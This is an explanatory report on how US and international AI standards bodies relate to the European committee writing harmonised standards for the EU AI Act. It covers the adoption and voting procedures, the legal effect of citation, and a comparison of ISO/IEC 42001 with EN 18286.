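# ANSI, ISO/IEC standards and the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

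## ANSI, the two AI committees and what a harmonised standard does

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit body that coordinates voluntary technical standards in the United States. It represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, through its US National Committee, in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A standard is an agreed document that sets out technical requirements or methods, such as what an AI system should log or how to test its accuracy.

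The AI standards with the most legal weight are European. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. A committee of European standards bodies writes these standards, and ANSI has no vote on it. ANSI votes on the international AI committee, which works on many of the same topics, and also runs that committee's secretariat.

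### ANSI and the international committee

The international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee through which ISO and IEC handle information technology. JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 in 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. Its members are national bodies, one per country, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) reports more than 50 participating members. Wael William Diab of Futurewei Technologies has chaired SC 42 from the start, and his term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO.

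A secretariat circulates drafts, runs ballots and organises meetings. ISO and IEC require it to stay neutral, so holding the post does not entitle ANSI to steer the text. The United States counts as one of the fifty-odd members in a ballot.

The US Technical Advisory Group, which is separate from ANSI, decides how to use that vote. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) as the group's administrator. The members of INCITS's AI committee agree on an American position and ANSI submits it. The committee's officers came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a firm called CertientAI, according to an older listing on INCITS's *AI* page, and may have changed since. Companies therefore have a large influence on the "US position" in SC 42, which need not match US government policy.

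An ANSI nominee will also chair the parent committee, JTC 1. In January 2026 ISO's technical management board appointed Laura Lindsay to the post for 2027 to 2029.

Europeans are still well represented in SC 42, where their national bodies vote. ISO also lists the European Commission and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) as liaison organisations, which can follow and contribute to the work but cannot vote.

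### The European committee

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. According to CEN-CENELEC, they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. The national standards bodies of European countries vote on the committee, including a few from outside the EU, such as the British, Swiss and Norwegian bodies. ANSI is excluded because it is not a member of CEN or CENELEC, not because the United States is outside the EU.

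ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered, and observers came from Japan and Canada. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses also took part. Commission officials attend such meetings without a vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its staff were registered as "European Counsellors", who explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them.

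ANSI is not a member of CEN or CENELEC, and neither of these accounts gives it any other role in JTC 21. It might still be able to have one, since the presence of Japanese and Canadian observers suggests that outsiders can attend but not vote.

American companies have a better route into JTC 21 than ANSI does. Experts join by applying through a national standards body, according to the European Commission's guide to AI Act standards. A US company with a subsidiary in Germany or Ireland can put forward its staff there, under that country's rules. They then work in the national "mirror committee", which settles the country's position on European and international drafts. Luxembourg's has 28 delegates and follows both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from the country's standards portal, Portail Qualité. An engineer on such a committee can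 work on both an international text and its European counterpart.

It is hard to establish how many JTC 21 experts work for American firms. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies are overrepresented. The European Commission answered with a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But it conceded that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. A Google employee appointed by the Irish body would appear only as an Irish appointee.

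The international committee, SC 42, has published more standards than the European committee, JTC 21. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 44 published and 48 in development for SC 42, against 18 and 35 for JTC 21. SC 42 had published 33 by November 2024, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The totals overlap because part of JTC 21's job is to adopt SC 42's standards as European ones under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements between the international and European bodies. They also include both documents that set requirements and reports that contain none. Three of the five published documents that the data sheet lists as major JTC 21 work are technical reports. For a company selling into Europe, the number of documents matters much less than which ones have legal effect under the AI Act, and none did in July 2026.

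### From request to Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to state "essential requirements" and leave the technical means to standards. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which contains the general rules for this, defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation law. An ISO/IEC standard does not meet that definition until CEN or CENELEC has adopted it in response to a request.

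The process therefore starts with the Commission, which issues a standardisation request with a deadline and a list of what it wants. CEN and CENELEC have a month to accept or refuse. The first AI request, M/593, dates from May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and CEN and CENELEC missed its deadline of April 2025. Its replacement is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613. This covers ten subjects:

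- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- logging
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

M/613 gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025. They missed that deadline too, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records in a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Under a recital of M/613 that directly affects ANSI's interests, CEN and CENELEC may base a harmonised standard wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC text only if they can ensure that it is compatible with the "purpose and approach" of the AI Act. This means consistency with the Act's definitions and obligations and with "Union values and principles", requirements that SC 42 did not write its standards to meet.

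JTC 21's working groups then draft the standards. Drafting was so slow that in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the final vote. Leaders of several of the AI standards projects objected. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' own rules. CEN and CENELEC replied, in effect, that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would stay open to all. But when the boards skip the vote, comments from the enquiry are left for the next version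 of the standard, which is a loss for anyone who depends on the enquiry to be heard.

Before the enquiry, the draft goes through a legal check, the HAS assessment (for "harmonised standards"), of whether it meets the request and the law. Outside consultants usually do this for the European Commission, but for the AI Act the Commission's own AI Office does it, using the consultants' checklist. Among other things, the officials check that others can reproduce the tests, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and that the draft does not interpret the law. A trial run on all the drafts in February 2025 found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Later that year, ETUC reported, the cybersecurity draft went back for a comprehensive rewrite after comments from the Commission.

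National bodies and the public comment on the draft during the enquiry. Anyone from a country with a CEN-CENELEC member can comment through that country's standards body without belonging to it. This gives the European subsidiaries of American firms, though not ANSI itself, a second way to take part. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, unless the boards have decided to skip it.

A standard that passes also needs an Annex Z, a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the law they support. The Commission will not cite a harmonised standard without one. The annex also shows which legal requirements the standard covers, and a provider gets the legal benefit only for those.

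Finally, the Commission decides whether the standard is satisfactory. If it is, the Commission publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the standard have legal effect. So far one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, also according to Digital Policy Alert. Between July and October, a company could follow the standard in full but gained no legal advantage from doing so.

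A member state or the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption is worth

The advantage is the "presumption of conformity". Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's guide, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who can still try to show that the system falls short. The Commission slightly overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers are then "automatically deemed compliant".

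Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission points providers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider that doesn't use one must still meet every requirement of the Act and must work out for itself how to prove it. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions the provider chose instead and to list any other standards it applied. That list can include an SC 42 standard, but the standard gives no presumption of conformity. It is one piece of evidence, which the authority may or may not find convincing.

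For some biometric systems, Article 43 lets a provider assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, the provider must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor designated under the Act. For the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems whether or not they have applied the standards.

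Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" where suitable standards are missing. In its reply to the Ombudsman, written before it had cited any AI standard, the Commission said it was not planning to use that power and preferred to fill gaps with guidance.

These formalities matter to Americans because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, as the Commission accepts following rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. American companies sell in the EU, but they can influence these standards only through European subsidiaries, and ANSI has no vote on them.

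The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that July, citing the late standards as one reason. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now sets 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Commission had first proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support tools. The final text has fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

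The standards may well not be ready in time. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the close of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft would need to finish its enquiry by about March 2027 to be of use on the first date, although skipping the vote would save some time. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends or replaces it.

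## How an ISO/IEC standard becomes a European one

Adopting a text that SC 42 has already written should be quicker than drafting a new one, and European standards bodies routinely adopt international standards in fields other than AI. About 35% of CEN's standards are identical to ISO ones, according to CEN and ISO's training presentation *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026). For CENELEC, which handles electrical technology, Tomlin (2017) reported in a webinar for people who draft standards that 72% were identical to IEC ones and another 6% adapted an IEC text. CEN-CENELEC now put the combined share at 80%.

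International texts are only slightly less common where EU law is involved. Of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation by the end of March 2026, 28.5% matched or were based on an ISO text.

### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice, and codified it in 2001. ISO leads joint work by default. CEN can lead only if it gives reasons and a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN agree. In SC 42, those members include the United States, so ANSI has a vote on whether CEN leads. Disputes go to the management boards of ISO and CEN. Either organisation can proceed alone if joint work fails to produce what it needs.

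The IEC and CENELEC made their first such agreement in Lugano in 1991, then replaced it in Dresden in 1996 and again in Frankfurt in 2016. The signed Frankfurt text, which CENELEC (2016) published as a guide, is dated 14 October, although CEN-CENELEC's *CENELEC and IEC cooperation* gives 17 October. The aims are to do the work mainly in the IEC, publish common standards faster and save effort. CENELEC must therefore offer its new projects to the IEC first, unless this would conflict with the needs of European stakeholders. The IEC leads any project it accepts.

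The Frankfurt Agreement kept the Dresden Agreement's preference for international work. It simplified parallel voting and introduced "EN IEC" numbers, which show that a European standard has an identical IEC text. EUROGIP's *The Dresden agreement is undergoing revision*, a French occupational-safety organisation's account of the changes planned in 2016, mentions two others that were included in the final agreement. Projects need a timeline, and CENELEC may finish the work itself if the IEC falls behind. A CENELEC member can also appeal against a standard after a positive vote.

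The two agreements have different defaults. A draft IEC standard goes to a vote in CENELEC automatically, unless CENELEC has put it on a list of exemptions. A draft ISO standard goes to a parallel vote in CEN only if both organisations have opened a project for it.

### Which rules apply to SC 42

SC 42 belongs to both ISO and the IEC, and JTC 21 to both CEN and CENELEC, so CEN-CENELEC's procedures for joint committees combine the Vienna and Frankfurt defaults. JTC 21 has to opt in to a new SC 42 project or to the adoption of a finished text, much as under the Vienna Agreement. But once Europe has adopted a standard from JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, later revisions enter the parallel procedure automatically, as under the Frankfurt Agreement. To keep a revision out, JTC 21 would have to ask the CEN and CENELEC technical boards for an exemption.

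JTC 21 also proposes either CEN or CENELEC as the lead organisation for each project, and only that organisation's members vote on the draft. Under the rules CEN-CENELEC (2026) apply, a standard passes in CEN if it gets at least 55% of the votes cast and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes and 71% of the weighted votes. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

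The international ballot uses a different test, which does not take population into account. ISO and IEC require two-thirds of the participating members that vote to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against.

### Adopting a finished text

In the simplest case, SC 42 has already published the standard. After an eight-week consultation, JTC 21 decides by simple majority, with one vote per country, whether to take it on. Stricter rules apply to standards that the Commission has requested. The draft then goes to a European enquiry, where national bodies comment and vote on it. If the result is positive, CEN skips the formal vote.

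If Europe rejects the text, the international standard is unchanged and there is no European version. If Europe wants changes, ISO and CEN prefer to revise the standard together. If they can't, CEN can publish a modified version, but it has to explain the changes and use a different number.

When a European standard passes, by whatever route, the national bodies must publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. They also observe a "standstill", usually from the day the project starts, during which they may not publish conflicting standards of their own. They can still publish an unmodified ISO or IEC standard during this period if no European standard exists yet.

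ISO and IEC standards are recommendations, so they do not oblige national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards. ANSI could vote for an SC 42 standard and leave a conflicting American one in place. The French body could do the same, but only until the SC 42 text became a European standard.

### Drafting in parallel under ISO/IEC lead

Adopting a finished ISO text is the less common route. In 2025, CEN published 476 standards under the Vienna Agreement but counted only 62 ISO adoptions, which suggests that ISO and CEN usually develop a standard in parallel.

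For an AI standard, an SC 42 working group would write the text under ISO and IEC rules. JTC 21 would receive early drafts and could comment on them and send representatives. The draft then goes to an international ballot and a European ballot at the same time, usually for twelve weeks. European countries vote in both, while ANSI votes only in the international one. The committee leading the project deals with the comments from both ballots, and the final draft goes to a second pair of ballots, which last eight weeks.

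If both sides approve, they publish identical standards. If only one does, ISO and CEN discuss whether to continue together, and one of them may publish alone, according to *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, a guide from KAN, a German occupational-safety body. Under the Frankfurt Agreement, if only CENELEC votes no, the IEC still publishes its standard and CENELEC can draw up "common modifications", which are European changes to the text. If only the IEC votes no, CENELEC can still adopt the draft as a European standard.

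If a draft is meant to become a harmonised standard, the European committee also has to supply the Annex Z, and the draft undergoes HAS assessment at several stages. According to CEN and ISO, a negative assessment before the final vote suspends the ballots in both organisations for up to twelve weeks. The leaders of the two committees have seven weeks to agree on a remedy. CEN and ISO recommend revising the draft and requesting another assessment, but the committees can also remove the link to EU law, separate the two projects or abandon the standard. A problem with European law can therefore delay a standard that countries outside Europe also want.

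### Drafting under European lead

If SC 42's non-European members agree to European lead, JTC 21 drafts the text under European rules. SC 42 receives the early drafts, and CEN commits to responding adequately to comments from ISO members outside Europe. As under ISO/IEC lead, the two sides hold parallel ballots, so ANSI still votes on the international version. The required majorities and the consequences of a rejection by one side are also the same.

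JTC 21 can also write a standard alone, without an international ballot. It declined joint development with ISO/IEC for two key standards that the AI Act calls for, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). International committees can adopt a European standard afterwards, but this is rare. Of the 1,497 standards ISO published in 2025, nine were adopted from CEN.

ANSI has no vote on European drafts, but it still has some access to them. Under the Vienna arrangements, CEN accepts comments on its drafts from ISO members outside CEN and circulates them. It reports the outcome to the manager of the corresponding ISO committee. For SC 42, that post comes with the secretariat, which ANSI holds. An ISO committee can also send up to four observers to a CEN meeting, preferably from countries outside CEN. If JTC 21 follows the same practice, an American could attend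 on behalf of SC 42, but would have to present SC 42's agreed view, which European countries help to decide.

### Two standards for logging

ISO/IEC 24970, which covers event logging in AI systems, is an example of parallel development. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.

SC 42's working group on foundational standards is responsible for the international text, and JTC 21's engineering group for its adoption in Europe. The draft went to the European enquiry on 20 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which links it to the AI Act. Voting closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the project page of the Serbian standards body, ISS. By early June the text had become a final draft both internationally and in Europe, according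 to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), published in a newsletter on AI regulation and standards. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body, DIN, lists the German version as a final draft and the international text as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", though the year in that title does not establish that ISO and IEC have published it.

JTC 21 is also writing its own logging standard, prEN 18229-1, which has no identical ISO/IEC text. It went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to CEN's members, so the 55% and 65% thresholds apply. If the enquiry ran for the usual twelve weeks, it closed in August. If the standard moves at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission could cite it before the first high-risk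 duties apply in December 2027.

The two texts overlap, and Smith describes them as a division of labour that serves Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the capabilities a logging system needs and a common model for the information it records, and SC 42 designed it for use with a risk management system. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the European draft as intended mainly for organisations "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, which is the AI Act's phrase for what providers do. These scopes suggest that the international standard would help engineers build the logging system, while the European one would explain what the Act requires of providers. A company selling in Europe may well want both, and an American company that has already followed ISO/IEC 24970 may still not meet Article 12.

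### What adoption leaves undone

If both sides approve the final draft and it becomes EN ISO/IEC 24970, a provider that follows it will gain the presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. The link to the AI Act in a catalogue is not enough. As of October 2026, the Commission had cited neither logging standard.

The legal test for adoption is weaker than the one for citation. An IEC standard need not support EU legislation to become a European one, but it must not conflict with it, according to CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Frankfurt Agreement* (2017). If there is a conflict, CENELEC can modify the text or exempt it from the parallel procedure. A standard that merely avoids conflict is still useful to an engineer, but it gives the Commission nothing to cite. This is why the committees can respond to a negative HAS assessment by removing the link to EU law and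 still get a European standard, though without the legal benefit.

### Two legal changes

The EU's Court of Justice made citation more important in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). An Irish builder had sued the supplier of stone aggregate used under a youth centre in Dublin after the building cracked. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for aggregates, EN 13242, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text written by a private organisation.

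The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It cited the legal effects of publication and the Commission's role in requesting and supervising work on the standard. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and the Irish court remained free to decide whether the stone was of the quality the sales contract required.

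Under the ruling, if the Commission cited EN ISO/IEC 24970, the Court could give a binding interpretation of wording that SC 42 had agreed. ISO, IEC and ANSI could not overrule that interpretation within the EU. The ruling also gives the Commission a good reason to examine a text closely before citing it, even if the text already works well in other countries.

The second change, Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, has applied since July 2023. It lets only national standards bodies decide whether to accept a standards request from the Commission, which new projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. This made the most difference at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies, including some from outside Europe, are members in their own right. They lost their vote on those decisions. National bodies already held the votes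 in CEN and CENELEC, which received the AI Act requests.

Under their *Voting policy*, CEN and CENELEC now count the votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, broadly the bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area. For other standards, a yes from the full membership is enough, and the second count matters only if the first fails. For a requested standard, the Blue-type members have the final say. If they vote no while the full membership votes yes, the technical boards look for a compromise, and if there is none, the Blue-type members decide by a weighted vote.

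The British and Swiss bodies therefore cannot push through an AI Act standard against the EU's members or block one that those members want. If a standard passes only on the Blue-type count, outside members that did not vote for it need not adopt it. Germany, France and the Netherlands together have more than 35% of the population in the Blue-type count, which is enough to stop a standard in CEN, even one that SC 42 has already approved.

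## Which AI standards Europe took from ISO/IEC and which it wrote itself

The Commission has cited one AI standard, EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote without SC 42. SC 42's work has still entered the European catalogue through adoption and joint projects, but mostly in supporting roles.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft of EN 18286, shows this division in an annex on how the AI Act standards fit together. Besides EN 18286 itself, the annex lists five "primary" drafts, all European-only. Four supporting standards supply technical methods, and two of them, on logging and language processing, are ISO/IEC texts. According to a note in the annex, the Official Journal does not cite every harmonised standard, so the supporting ones may never have legal effect of their own.

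The table shows the main standards as of December 2026. Some of the stages come from national standards bodies, which set their own dates for public comment on European drafts. The risk management draft was open for comment in Finland from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), but DIN (2026) took comments on a German and English version from September to November. Two pages from the Lithuanian body, LSD's *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN ISO/IEC 42102* (2026), give dates for two other drafts. EVS (2026), the Estonian body, lists the adopted version of ISO/IEC 42001, and DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006:2026* (2026) covers a companion standard for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

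| Route | Standard and subject | AI Act article | Latest known stage | Source for stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted from SC 42 | EN ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | None | Published; valid in Estonia from 1 April 2026 | EVS |
| Adopted from SC 42 | prEN ISO/IEC 42006, bodies certifying AI management systems | None identified | German comment period ended 24 September 2026 | DIN |
| Joint | prEN ISO/IEC 24970, event logging | 12 | Final draft, June 2026 | Smith |
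| Joint | prEN ISO/IEC 23282, evaluating language-processing systems | 15 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Joint | ISO/IEC 24029-3, robustness of neural networks | 15 | International ballot open, December 2025 | ETUC |
| Joint | prEN ISO/IEC 42102, describing AI methods and capabilities | None identified | Lithuanian comment period ended 21 August 2026 | LSD |
| European-only | EN 18286, quality management | 17, 72 and part of 11 | Cited 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
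| European-only | prEN 18228, risk management | 9 | German comment period ended 11 November 2026 | DIN |
| European-only | prEN 18229-1, logging | 12 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| European-only | prEN 18229, parts on transparency and human oversight | 13 and 14 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| European-only | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 | ETUC |
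| European-only | prEN 18281, evaluating computer vision systems | 15 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| European-only | prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 15 | Lithuanian comment period ended 14 July 2026 | LSD |
| European-only | prEN 18283, bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| European-only | prEN 18284, datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
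| European-only | prEN 18285, conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

The accuracy and robustness draft has no number in the table because JTC 21 seems to have reorganised the series. In late 2025 the draft was prEN 18229-2, and part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026 Portail Qualité listed a separate part for each of those three subjects and had no entry for accuracy and robustness.

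### The Joint Research Centre's case for new texts

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, made the technical case against relying on SC 42's standards. Its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, written soon after the Act became law in 2024, argues that international AI standards focus on organisations and tend to protect the objectives of those that use AI, while the Act regulates products and protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It adds that any standard's requirements must be precise enough to check, and that a document containing only guidance cannot support the presumption of conformity.

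Despite its criticisms, the JRC thought SC 42's planned taxonomy of transparency information could be "a solid foundation" if it covered risks to individuals and society. SC 42 published that taxonomy in 2025 as ISO/IEC 12792. The JRC also saw some use for ISO/IEC work on robustness and for the ISO/IEC 27000 security standards. Its complaint that existing international standards did not address many generative AI systems is now partly out of date. According to ETUC, SC 42's members had approved generative AI amendments to two of its basic standards by December 2025.

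### Whose risks

The JRC's first objection is strongest on risk management. SC 42's standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on ISO 31000, a general risk standard. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives.

The European draft prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), addresses harm to people. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and under its scope clause it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or the environment counts as harm only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

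Suppose a recruitment tool ranks older applicants lower. A company following ISO/IEC 23894 could treat this mainly as a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity, and accept it if both seemed unlikely. Under prEN 18228, the provider has to assess the harm to the applicants, whether or not any of them would sue. The provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates the risks and reduces them in a set order of preference. Finally, it tests the measures and judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, individually and together.

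The objection is weaker against ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, which requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and societies. But an organisation only has to consider the results when it assesses its risks, and it assesses those risks in line with its own AI policy and objectives.

### Organisation or product

prEN 18228 also fits the JRC's second objection well, since its introduction describes it as product-safety risk management. Quality management is a less clear case. EN 18286 is itself a standard for organisations, because Article 17 regulates how a provider runs its business.

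The draft of EN 18286 ties an organisation's procedures to particular products more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It requires a provider to have test plans, technical documentation and instructions for each AI system, and to monitor the system until it is no longer in use. ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations that only use AI as well as those that provide it, and a certificate applies to the management system, not to any product.

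JTC 21 did not adopt SC 42's approach to managing AI, but in writing its own texts it kept much of SC 42's vocabulary and drew on an older ISO/IEC tradition of product safety. The draft of EN 18286 takes its machine-learning terms from SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989, its definition of a hazard from an ISO/IEC guide on safety, and its definition of risk control from another guide on medical devices. "European-only" therefore describes who approved the text more accurately than it describes the origin of its ideas.

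### How precise the requirements are

ISO/IEC 23894 fails the JRC's precision test because it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so it passes at least that part of the test.

The European texts are less precise than the JRC's argument might suggest. prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. The draft of EN 18286 requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" and leaves the numbers to the provider. Its most exact rule sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which are already in Article 73 of the Act. Its list of data management tasks, from acquisition to retention, follows Article 17 almost word for word.

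The JRC accepted that standards could not set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted the standards to tell providers how to choose, test and document their measures. The European drafts give more of this guidance than ISO/IEC 42001, but a provider and an authority could follow the same clause and still disagree about whether a system is accurate enough.

### ISO/IEC 42001 against EN 18286

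SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, and companies can have an independent body certify them to it. From 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, JTC 21 put the text to a European enquiry for direct adoption, and it passed without changes. The British standards body's page for the adopted version, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (BSI, 2026), reports no technical differences from the 2023 text.

Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 gave it no legal effect under the AI Act. EVS lists "None" for the standard's related directives or regulations. According to ETUC, this is because ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, and JTC 21 expected EN 18286 to do so.

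Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a documented quality management system with thirteen elements, including a compliance strategy, design controls, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and clear lines of responsibility. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with many of these, but the organisation sets its own AI objectives and can leave out controls from the standard's Annex A if it justifies doing so. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. This is a deliberate departure from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which also includes customer expectations in its definition of quality.

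Three clauses show the difference. The EN 18286 column follows the October 2025 draft, and the published standard may number some clauses differently.

| Element of Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | Clause 5.2: an AI policy that provides a framework for objectives and commits the organisation to applicable requirements and continual improvement | Clause 5.2: a quality policy with the same elements, which must also put the provider's regulatory strategy into effect |
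| Compliance strategy, Article 17(1)(a) | No corresponding clause | Clause 4.4: a strategy for meeting each essential requirement, with evidence to justify any method other than a cited standard or a common specification |
| Serious incidents, Article 17(1)(i) | Control A.8.4: a plan for telling users about incidents | Clause 9.5: a report to the authorities within two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents |

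The two policy clauses are similar because JTC 21 adapted its version from ISO/IEC 42001, according to a note in the draft. A company could probably satisfy both with one document.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ more on incident reporting. If a patient dies after a hospital's triage software ranks the case as not urgent, the software's maker would need a plan for informing the hospital under ISO/IEC 42001. Under EN 18286, it would also have to investigate whether its system contributed to the death and, if a link were established or reasonably plausible, report the death to the authorities within ten days.

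The missing compliance strategy matters most for the Act. An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has committed to meeting whatever requirements apply, but it need not have worked out how a particular high-risk system meets each requirement in Articles 9 to 15.

### What EN 18286 covers

The draft's Annex ZA links the standard's clauses to all thirteen elements of Article 17(1), to Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and to the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires technical documentation. However, the link for risk management applies only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, which EN 18286 does not cover. The annex marks Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, as "Not covered". The final annex and Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 determine the legal effect, and either could be narrower than the draft.

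The draft of EN 18286 lists seven groups of essential requirements for high-risk systems, but Annex ZA covers only part of one, technical documentation. A provider that follows the standard in full still has to show by other means that its data is suitable, that people can oversee the system, and that the system is accurate, robust and secure. BSI's description of EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" is therefore too broad.

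### What a certified company can reuse

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably keep its document controls, training records and management reviews under the draft of EN 18286, provided it adds the AI Act's requirements to them. The draft includes a table that matches the two standards' clauses on scope, documentation, leadership, planning, resources, evaluation and improvement. The company's records of corrective action need the least work, because the draft copies that part of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. The company could also keep an internal channel for reporting concerns about AI, although the draft only recommends one.

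The table leaves two entries blank: the compliance strategy and all of clause 9, on operation and control. Clause 9 covers suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, so most of the new work is likely to be there. The blank entry for clause 9 slightly overstates the gap, because the part on corrective action comes from ISO/IEC 42001.

An American company that got a certificate to satisfy customers at home will have much of the administration in place, but it will need a separate check against EN 18286 before it can rely on the presumption of conformity.

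### What writing new standards cost in time

The Commission cited EN 18286 eighteen months after the original deadline of April 2025. The other nine subjects in its current request still have no cited standard.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC introduced measures to speed up work on the standards, aiming to have them ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. Most will miss that target. The risk management standard was still open for comment in Germany in November, and the datasets and bias standards were still drafts in July. The measures allowed EN 18286 to skip the formal vote, but it still went through one, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026).

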